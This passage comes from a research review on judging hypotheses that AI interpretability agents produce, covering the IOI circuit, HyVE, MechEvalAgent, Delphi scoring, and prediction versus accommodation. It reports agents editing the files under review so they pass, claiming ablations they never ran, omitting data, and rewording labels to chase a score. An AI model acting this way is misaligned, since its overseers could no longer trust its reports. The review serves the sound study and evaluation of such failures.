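An agent can also match the published answer because it has memorised it. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, could recite the IOI circuit, and GPT-5, the judge, had memorised parts of it too. Nobody would have noticed this from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, used its own wording for most of its explanations, and scored well short of perfect. Its recall also contained errors, such as listing heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads, which they are not in the published grouping.

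It is harder to rule out that an agent guessed an explanation than that it recalled one from memory. When asked about the boxes task, Claude replied every time that it didn't know the circuit, but it often sketched roughly the right algorithm: link each object to its box, find the box mentioned in the last sentence, and copy its object. There may be few other sensible ways to do the task, and a model can use general knowledge of how transformers usually work to guess much of the algorithm without any data.

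Haklay and colleagues tried to measure how much the IOI explanations owed to evidence by corrupting the evidence. They shuffled each experimental result, for instance by giving tokens one another's probabilities, and returned a mixture to the system:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The accuracy of both systems fell sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence; a system that worked entirely from memory would do as well at $\alpha=1$ as at $\alpha=0$. At lower levels accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because memory filled the gaps or because the pattern was still visible. The second explanation is quite plausible, because if a head gives the right name a probability of 0.9, the mixture at $\alpha=0.7$ still gives it at least 0.27. The right name also recurs across sentences, while the shuffled results favour a different token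 each time.

Reversing the evidence is a stricter test than blurring it. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with agents that analyse biological data. For each question, they made one version of the data without the relevant evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. An agent got full credit only if it answered correctly on the original data, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was missing, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. On 18 questions about individual cells, agents using Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without any, but only 41% of their runs earned full credit. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene that was the answer was missing, because the researchers had deleted it, but still gave it as the answer.

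Zhang and Li also show that no score computed from a single run can detect this. Two agents might take identical steps and give identical answers on the original data, even though only one would change its answer if the data changed. Any score based on that run must be the same for both.

Someone studying an interpretability agent could use the same method by showing the agent results from a head with a quite different role, labeling them "9.9", and checking whether it still described a head that copies names. Hiding the labels might also help. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of their tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

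### Scoring groups of heads without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that needs no human answers. After the agent has described every head in a circuit, Claude groups heads that supposedly do the same job. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the network's output very little.

A head has two sets of weights that matter here. The KQ weights determine which positions it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it writes into the residual stream. Haklay and colleagues swapped each set separately between two heads, on 40 examples of the task, and defined the distance between the heads as

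$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's next-token probabilities before and after the swap, which is zero if the swap changes nothing. They then calculated a standard measure of grouping, the silhouette score. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, it is

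$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative average means that heads tend to be closer to some other group than to their own. The last column below gives the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between this score and agreement with the published groups.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
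| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

Both systems beat random grouping, but the human researchers did better than either on most tasks. Results varied a good deal between runs, and the best groupings of the acronym heads scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. The score could therefore help someone choose among several runs of the same agent.

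However, it can't rank explanations, such as the five hypotheses about head 9.9, because it doesn't depend on the descriptions. An agent that grouped the heads perfectly but attached every description to the wrong group would get the same score as one that matched them correctly.

### One hypothesis at a time

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memory by using circuits that are not famous. Its benchmark consists of 84 small transformers that earlier researchers trained to carry out the steps of short computer programs in known components. The right explanation of each of the 163 components therefore follows from the program. Each component also has one of five role tags. An indicator detects a property of a token, an aggregator summarises several positions, a router moves content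 between positions, a mapper transforms each position separately, and a combiner merges two or more signals.

The agent HyVE (for "hypothesize, validate, explain") goes through the same stages for every component. In one example, a transformer takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". HyVE first observed that the MLP layer's outputs for "x" were far from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly identical to one another. It hypothesised that the layer detects "x", and tested this by patching in the output for another letter where the input had an "x", and vice versa. The model's answers changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

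If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, with a limit of three. It is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation, which is stricter than what many human researchers do. But HyVE never compares two unrefuted hypotheses. It accepts the first one that passes a test, so its choice depends heavily on how hard the test was to pass.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The table's scores for test plans are human ratings on a smaller sample, and the last column is from a separate study of Llama-3-8B.

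| Model | Role tags right | Descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks right | Code that ran | Test plans (0 to 2) | Llama components right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | not run |

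The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer has one of the other three tags. Labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 64% right without any experiments.

The task scores record whether HyVE worked out what the whole circuit does, but HyVE can name the task correctly even if it misunderstands the components. It sees examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and it is instructed to trust these over its account of the mechanism if the two conflict. Its descriptions of individual components are a better guide to whether it understood the mechanism, and no model scored above 0.59 on those.

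Testing helped Claude and Gemini most. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept the first hypothesis, the share of tasks answered correctly fell from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 83% to 69% with Gemini, but by three points or less with the other two models. Removing the observation stage hurt Claude more, lowering its share to 57%. First guesses were evidently often right if the model had looked at the component before guessing.

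Khan and colleagues then gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same underlying model and information as HyVE but no prescribed stages. It intervened causally on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still got as many tasks right as HyVE did, about 77%, so the task descriptions alone gave no reason to prefer one system's work to the other's.

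### Tests that every rival would pass

Most of HyVE's hypotheses followed from its observations, at least with the three stronger models. Problems arose more often in testing, where either the code failed or the experiment could not have distinguished the hypothesis from a close rival even though the code worked. Newer models can probably avoid more of the code failures.

The circuit that counts "x" is another example. HyVE hypothesised that the circuit's attention head computes the running fraction of "x"s and attends mainly to positions with an "x". It planned to test this by replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the answers got worse. The head does compute the fraction, but it does so by attending equally to all the letters so far and averaging the signal from the MLP layer. The ablation should make the answers equally worse under either attention pattern, so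 that result would not support the claim about where the head attends. Looking at the attention weights on a few well-chosen strings would have settled that question.

Human raters gave this plan one point out of two because it tested whether the head matters but not how it works. GPT-5.4's test plans got the highest ratings, although barely half of its code ran. These ratings are rough. The two raters' Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for test plans and 0.83 for descriptions. Raters apparently find it harder to judge whether an experiment tests a hypothesis than to check a hypothesis against a known answer.

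Confusing correlation with causation was most harmful in the study of Llama-3-8B, a much larger model not designed to contain a particular circuit. The model's task was to add three numbers. Khan and colleagues chose ten components, some of which look important but have very little effect. For example, under the logit lens, the right answer is among the last MLP layer's top five tokens in 57% of cases, but setting the layer's output to zero lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark by a small margin, often took signals like this as evidence that a component was causing the answer, and it described only one of the ten correctly.

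Claude described eight correctly, and for head 16.1 a refuted hypothesis led it to a better one. It first hypothesised that this head was the main one carrying the third number to the end of the sentence, but removing the head changed nothing. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup. If so, removing it should matter once the heads that normally do the job are gone. The researchers' own check confirmed this prediction, with accuracy at 41% without the two other heads and 12% without all three. One circuit is a small sample, but it suggests that a model's score on tidy artificial circuits is a poor predictor of how it will handle misleading evidence in a real one.

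### Checking the code as well as the conclusion

Because a reader of the final explanation would see none of this, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Story is Not the Science* for examining an agent's whole record. Their reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, receives the research plan, code, data and report. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, runs the code, tries to reproduce the findings without seeing the report, and looks for signs that the findings hold for other models or data. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 10 of these by repeating published work and 10 by exploring open questions, and human researchers produced the other 10.

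More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the evidence justified the conclusion. Many failures were routine, such as missing packages, but others concerned the main claim itself. One agent had repeated the IOI study and reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit by itself achieved −4.2% of the original model's performance. Another reported a circuit as important even though ablating it did less damage than ablating random components. A third calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the others.

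*MechEvalAgent*, an earlier summary of the project by Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), describes agents that claim to have run ablations when their code shows that they did not. Even a careful reader could not detect this from the report alone.

Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and agreed with the humans on more than 80% of checks. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%. The human reviewers had also written the paper, and only one of them examined each project, so the comparison is not fully independent. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass. It also missed problems that the humans caught, including a figure that an agent had presented as an average over several tasks when it came from just one.

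### What the record should count for

The ranking should depend on the evidence for each hypothesis, not on how diligently an agent investigated it. The way an agent arrived at a hypothesis doesn't make it true or false, and even a careless agent can be right. The record of the investigation matters because it shows how strong the agent's evidence is.

A ranking should first take into account the rival explanations an agent considered. If the record shows that a particular result counted against a rival, the surviving hypothesis should move up relative to that rival. Listing rivals without such evidence should not raise a hypothesis's rank. All five hypotheses about head 9.9 assumed that the head itself picks out the right name, so they covered fewer real alternatives than two hypotheses that disagreed about what causes what would have.

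The next check is whether each test could have failed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, which would have researchers ask of any result, even a welcome one, "what would the evidence look like if my hypothesis were wrong?" If the evidence would look the same, as with the ablation of the head that computes a fraction, the result should not change the ranking, however much work it took. An experiment that appears in the agent's report but not in its code should not count as evidence.

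Agents don't reliably ask Popper's question unprompted. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents in chemistry, physics and related fields. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the records, and made a claim they never tested in 53%. They revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. The models were older (the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also did the labelling), and the tasks did not involve interpretability. The researchers concluded that the surrounding software makes little difference and that improvement has to come from the model. HyVE gives some reason to doubt this, because its fixed stages call for a causal test that the same model often skipped without them.

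Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent states its confidence in each hypothesis when proposing it, and ties every later change to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work never wrote down a belief and updated it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando likewise keep an audit trail linking each hypothesis about a feature to its tests. Such records should include failed hypotheses, which polished reports tend to leave out. For example, knowing why Claude's first hypothesis about head 16.1 was wrong is part of the reason to believe its second.

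Recall is the hardest of these to judge, because a remembered answer may still be a good one. If an agent has read Wang and colleagues and repeats their claim that head 9.9 copies names, its answer has whatever support their experiments provided. But it isn't independent confirmation, so it shouldn't raise the rank of the published explanation. Any experiments the agent actually ran still count, provided they could have come out differently. When the result matters, someone can rerun the agent with the heads renamed or the evidence reversed. Until that has been done, agreement with a famous paper is best treated as recall.

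## Scoring a hypothesis by its predictions

Reading an agent's full record takes too long when an SAE has thousands of features to label, so most pipelines rank labels by an automated score of how well each label predicts when its feature activates.

The idea behind these scores is the likelihood from Bayes' rule, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call it the accuracy of an explanation. Let $y_i$ be 1 if a feature activates on text $x_i$ and 0 if it stays silent. If the texts are independent of one another, the likelihood of a hypothesis $H$ on the data $D$ is

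$$P(D\mid H)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x_i,H)$$

A label such as "the phrase 'so far'" contains no probabilities, however, so pipelines use a language model, the scorer, to work out what the label implies for each text. Suppose the scorer answers only yes or no, and each answer has the same probability $q$ of being right. If $r$ of its $n$ answers are right, the likelihood is $q^{r}(1-q)^{n-r}$. For any $q$ above one half, this grows with $r$, so ranking labels by likelihood or by the percentage of right answers gives the same order.

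The shortcut relies on two assumptions that cause problems in practice: that the scorer reads every label equally well, and that missing an activation is as likely as predicting one that doesn't happen.

### Simulating a neuron

The scores in use today descend from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, whose one-shot routine had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

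$$r=\frac{\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring explanation might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later checked whether neurons activate on all and only the inputs their explanations pick out. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates.

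Part of the reason is that researchers usually tested on a mix of the passages with the strongest activations and some random ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, illustrated the problem in 2024 with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The broad label has high recall (it identifies most of the real activations) but low precision (many of the activations it predicts are not real). A simulator using the broad label would predict an activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation, because such a test has few passages in which "stop" appears and the feature is inactive.

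### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI went on to build Delphi, an open-source library that many researchers now use to label SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argue that because an SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, a label mainly needs to predict whether the feature activates, and how strongly matters much less. Delphi therefore treats the label as a yes-or-no classifier. Its detection score works as follows:

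1. Run the network on a large body of text (10 million tokens in their experiments) and record where the feature activates.
2. Divide the activating passages into ten groups by strength and take ten from each, then add 100 random passages on which the feature is silent.
3. Show the scorer the label and five shuffled passages at a time, and have it answer 1 or 0 for each.
4. Compute the share of answers that are right.

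Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. If the label concerns positions in American football, the scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one about offensive line coaches in which the marked words are "about" and "men".

Detection and fuzzing each cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. On both, a random label scores about 0.51, so the useful range is 0.51 to 1. The median label for a real SAE feature scored about 0.75. Fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters judged how well a label described particular passages, so they had little opportunity to mark down a label for being too broad.

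It helps to have both scores because they can disagree. One label in Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark about formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When a passage has the word "is" marked, the scorer can recognise it as a linking verb. But almost every passage contains a linking verb, so the label doesn't help the scorer tell which passages activate the feature.

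### A broad label and a narrow one

Even a good detection score can rank two labels the wrong way round. Suppose a test has 20 sentences that activate a feature and 20 that don't, and the scorer tries two rival labels on them:

| Label | Activating sentences identified | False alarms | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Narrow | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 32 of 40 (80%) |

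The broad label scores higher. If $q = 0.9$ in the formula above, its three extra correct predictions make the data $9^3 = 729$ times as probable as they are under the narrow label.

But half the sentences in this test activate the feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose a feature activates on one token in a thousand and the error rates in the table also hold for tokens. In a million tokens, the broad label would then identify 950 of the 1,000 activations, but it would also produce false alarms on 20% of the other 999,000 tokens, or 199,800. About one in 211 of its positive predictions would be right.

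The narrow label identifies 600 activations, but its precision also depends on its false-alarm rate, which the test barely measured. Finding no false alarms in 20 sentences is consistent with a rate as high as 14%. Even a 1% rate would produce 9,990 false alarms, and about 94% of the label's positive predictions would be wrong. Reasonable confidence that at least half of the positive predictions are right would require roughly 5,000 silent examples with no false alarms.

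Testing on text in its natural proportions is not enough, because a label that never predicts activation would be right 99.9% of the time. It is better to report precision and recall separately, and to estimate precision at the feature's real frequency. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for its Delphi-style labels on balanced tests. Recall was low because the labels described the strongest activations, while the test also included weaker ones.

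### Careful labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) read Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 of them failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Seven described the inputs to features that are better understood by their effect on the output. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were hard to read, including an 89-word list of days and times that could have been written in 14 words.

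They then built an agent to avoid these failures. It could write test sentences, look at weak activations as well as strong ones, steer the network (amplify or suppress a feature while the network generates text), and ask for the score of a draft label. For comparison, interpretability experts wrote labels using similar tools. The table gives average scores on the 27 features that all three methods labelled.

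| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The embedding score uses a small language model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, and checks whether the label is closer to the activating passages than to the non-activating ones. The experts did almost as well as the others on this score. Nearly all of their deficit comes from detection and fuzzing, where the scorer has to understand the label and apply it.

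For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label scored 59%. The experts' label also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts' label, so a reader who applied both perfectly would identify at least as many activations with the experts' label. That reader would make extra mistakes with the experts' label only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't activate the feature, and a random sample will have very few of those. So the scorer most likely misapplied the longer label.

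Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest why this happens to careful labels in general. A feature's strongest activations often show a clean pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. Someone who investigates the weaker activations adds qualifications to the label, which lead to scoring errors. A label about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways held up when the researchers tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection, which is worse than guessing.

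Another expert label described a feature as predicting a next word related to applications. It scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The scorer may have read this label correctly. The detection test requires the scorer to identify which passages activate the feature, and a description of what the network will write next helps only indirectly.

### How the agent came to chase the score

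The agent had the steering tool for recognising features of this last kind, but rarely used it. What it learned by steering did not raise a label's detection or fuzzing score, though this does not settle whether steering provides good causal evidence. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions to improve its results, its labels became increasingly like Delphi's.

In one run, the agent tested four theories about a feature over five rounds, as intended. It then reworded its label 45 times in a row without running another experiment, and gained two percentage points, or four answers on a test of 200 passages. In other runs, it found a correct explanation partway through and then revised it into a worse one.

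A simple script scored higher than both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the label with the highest score. A researcher who had only the scores would have concluded that the script's labels explained the features best.

All of this can happen without the agent intending to cheat. It could see the score and had been told to improve its label, and rewording the label is an easy way to raise the score. Hiding the final score from the agent until it has finished is an obvious remedy, but the people who adjust its instructions can still tune it to the test without noticing.

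### Whether the features or the scorer set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest another explanation for their results, which is that the features themselves may limit how well any label can score. An SAE may divide one concept among several features, or a specific feature may take over some cases from a more general one. One feature may also respond to unrelated things. No short label would describe such features accurately, so every method's scores would have the same upper limit.

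Two findings support this reading. The agent and Delphi tended to do well and badly on the same features, with a correlation of 0.81 between their scores. The best score any method reached on each feature also averaged 92% for features that respond mainly to a single token, but 77% for features whose activations are spread over many tokens.

However, the experts averaged only 70% on the features that respond mainly to a single token. Both automated methods found clean labels for those features, so a ceiling cannot explain the experts' low scores. The scorer seems to be at least part of the problem. Each reading could be true of different features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call the evidence for their own reading weak.

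The study also covers only 27 features from one layer of one SAE, and one fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the automated labelling and scoring. The experts wrote their labels to satisfy criteria that the researchers had chosen, so "better" partly means better by those criteria. Paulo and colleagues had found that labels written by a human scored about the same as those written by language models, so human labels don't always score badly on these tests.

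Rescoring the same labels with a stronger model would help settle the matter. If the experts' scores rose sharply and Delphi's did not, the original scorer was the limiting factor. Earlier results show that the choice of scorer matters. Smaller models give the same labels lower detection and fuzzing scores, and EleutherAI's first scorers mostly failed to reject passages with the wrong tokens marked. At a minimum, comparisons of rival labels should use the same scorer and the same passages.

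### Fitting old data and predicting new data

An agent that rewords a label until its score rises is fitting the label to data it already has. Philosophers say that a hypothesis accommodates data it was designed to fit, and predicts data it fits without having been designed to. They disagree about whether accommodated data support a hypothesis less than predicted data do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) presents an example by Patrick Maher. Someone watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Someone else writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person much more about the last toss, although both propose the same sequence. Maher explains this by arguing that the second person probably has a reliable method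 of prediction.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and Keynes thought the hypothesis was stronger because of that reason, not because of the prediction. Many philosophers now accept a compromise called weak predictivism, which holds that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the hypothesis, though they disagree about what that merit is.

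In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) argues that whether data support a theory depends on whether someone used them to fill in a detail the theory had left open, not on when the data became known. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A 19th-century physicist could pass the light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright bands, and calculate the wavelength. If light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength, but it doesn't support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would just have led to a different wavelength.

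Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations were on passages about buffers. From these passages, a language model wrote a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The passages are good evidence for "buffer" over other concepts if the feature represents a concept at all. The weaker activations cast doubt on this, because they were also on "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A label written from the whole range of activations included these, and scored 93% on detection, compared with 74% for the label about the concept.

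Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue instead that accommodation, or building a hypothesis to fit known data, is a defect only when the method does not guard against overfitting. Data contain accidents as well as patterns, and a hypothesis that fits the accidents too closely will predict new data badly. They compare Annie, who builds a theory to fit all the data, with Penny, who uses part of the data and successfully predicts the rest. How the theories were built is irrelevant if Annie and Penny arrive at the same one, or if one can measure directly how well each theory balances fit against simplicity. Penny's success is informative when nobody can make that comparison.

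Nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters in a label written in English, although description length is one attempt to measure something similar. Success on fresh passages is therefore usually the most practical evidence that a label isn't overfitted.

Mayo (2014) asks whether using the same data twice changes what the fit shows. It doesn't when a teacher averages a class's test scores, because those scores are conclusive evidence for the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this case with a study that compared many childhood experiences with many later traits and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations would probably have appeared even if none of the experiences had any effect. Trying 45 wordings and reporting the best score is more like the childhood study than the class average.

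Accommodation may have one advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who can design a hypothesis to fit the data has less reason to tamper with it. This matters for agents that report their own experiments, since some have left out results or described experiments they never ran. If ordinary code chooses the test passages and records the activations, a successful prediction no longer depends on the agent's honesty.

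### Fresh passages and hard ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy from fruitfulness, which is the probability that an explanation gives to data that wasn't available when the explanation was proposed. They compare accuracy to performance on a model's training examples, and fruitfulness to performance on a held-out test set. For a label, this means setting some passages aside and testing it on them once, after the agent has settled on the wording.

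Held-out passages protect against overfitting, but not against a weakness that both sets of passages share. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but it would get a nearly perfect detection score on old and new passages alike, because random silent passages hardly ever contain "stop". A single sentence like "Please stop here" would reveal the error.

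Researchers have several ways to find such adversarial examples:

- They can use passages that activate a similar feature, one whose direction in the SAE's decoder is close to that of the feature under study.
- They can replace an activating word with a synonym and check whether the feature still activates.
- They can ask a language model to write sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and run these through the network. EleutherAI did this for 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of them the sentences failed to activate the feature.
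- They can ask an agent to write sentences designed to refute its own label. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used sentences about music videos to show that one feature responds to recorded evidence, and not to videos in general.

These methods find different errors. Testing a feature on sentences written from its label can show that the label is too broad, but a label that is too narrow passes easily. If the label is "'stop' after 'don't'", every sentence written from it will activate the feature, and none will show that "won't stop" also activates it. Finding what a label has left out requires looking at the feature's real activations, including the weak ones.

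Accuracy on adversarial examples is also a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary text, because adversarial examples are chosen to be difficult, so it is best reported separately. An adversarial set helps decide which of two labels is closer to the truth, while a large random sample helps estimate how often a label will be wrong in use.

### Deriving predictions from the hypothesis alone

Longer hypotheses need a more careful test, because an agent can understand a mechanism better or worse than its written hypothesis suggests. If the agent that proposed the hypothesis also makes the predictions, it may rely on data and calculations that the hypothesis doesn't mention. The benchmark in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this by having one model propose the hypothesis and another make the predictions.

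Its 300 tasks come from 14 fields of natural science and do not concern neural networks. In each task, a hidden mechanism taken from a published paper generates data, and an agent studies the data and writes a hypothesis in ordinary prose. A separate model, the interpreter, sees only this hypothesis and a list of comparisons, each between two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the concentration of a chemical. For each comparison, the interpreter gives probabilities that the outcome will decrease, stay the same or increase.

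Let $t_q$ be the true direction of change in comparison $q$, $\hat t_q$ the direction that the interpreter considers most probable, and $p_H(t_q\mid q)$ the probability it gives to the true one. Over a set $Q$ of comparisons, the two scores are

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}[\hat t_q=t_q],\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\log p_H(t_q\mid q)$$

Multiplying log loss by $-|Q|$ gives the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities, so a lower log loss means a higher likelihood. The table shows some results for the harder tasks.

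| What the interpreter read | Agreement | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 97.5% | 0.13 |
| True mechanism, in words only | 82.9% | 0.54 |
| Hypotheses by the best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 50.8% | 1.32 |
| Hypotheses by an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.8% | 1.88 |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 39.9% | 3.15 |
| No hypothesis | 16.8% | 2.00 |

The mismatched hypotheses show why the probabilities are useful. Judged by agreement alone, they score higher than the agent that used Claude Sonnet 5, partly because Xie and colleagues treated missing or invalid answers as if there were no hypothesis. But the interpreter was often confident and wrong when it used a mismatched hypothesis. Log loss penalises such errors heavily, so it correctly ranks the mismatched hypotheses last.

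The results for the true mechanism also show that a hypothesis can lose points without being false. A correct description in words scored about 15 points lower than the same mechanism with equations. An agent that scored 83% on these tasks might therefore have correct hypotheses that lack only numbers.

The method would transfer easily to hypotheses about a network. The interpreter could be given a label and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "won't stop" and "will stop", and predict how the feature's activation should change. It should also make predictions with a mismatched label and with no label, to show how well it can score by guessing. The remaining control would use known mechanisms, like those in the small transformers that Khan and colleagues used. If the correct description of a component scores badly, the interpreter or the comparisons are at fault.

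## Simplicity

It's easy to make a hypothesis fit known data better by adding qualifications and exceptions, so most accounts of how to choose between theories reward simplicity as well as fit. But "simplicity" has several meanings, and it isn't obvious why a simpler hypothesis would be more likely to be true.

### Three measures that can disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities that a hypothesis posits. Conciseness is the hypothesis's description length, the number of bits needed to write it in some code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the hypothesis.

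Suppose a feature activates on every prime number below 1,000 and no other numbers. One hypothesis is a list of all 168 primes, which takes 1,680 bits at 10 bits per number. Another is the phrase "prime numbers below 1,000", which takes 200 bits at 8 bits per character. The phrase is far more concise, but the two have similar Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print the list. It is unclear which is more parsimonious, since the list can be counted as positing 168 numbers or one set.

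Each measure of simplicity also depends on a choice of what to count or how to encode it. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) contains 26 entities if one counts heads, but only a handful if one counts kinds of head. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that parsimony counts a very complicated object and a very simple one as one entity each. Description length depends on the code. A list of the primes below 1,000 takes about 1,000 bits if the code uses one bit per number to mark whether it is prime, and a phrase describing the list would be much longer in a language with no word for "prime". Switching programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for very long objects, but it can exceed every difference in complexity between hypotheses of one or two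 sentences. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people use one of the other measures or an approximation.

### Why simplicity might be evidence

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave an influential answer in 1994, based on overfitting, the problem that Hitchcock and Sober later discussed, which gets worse as a family of hypotheses gains adjustable parameters. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had proved in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, one can estimate how well a family will predict new data of the same kind by

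$$\log L_{\max}-k$$

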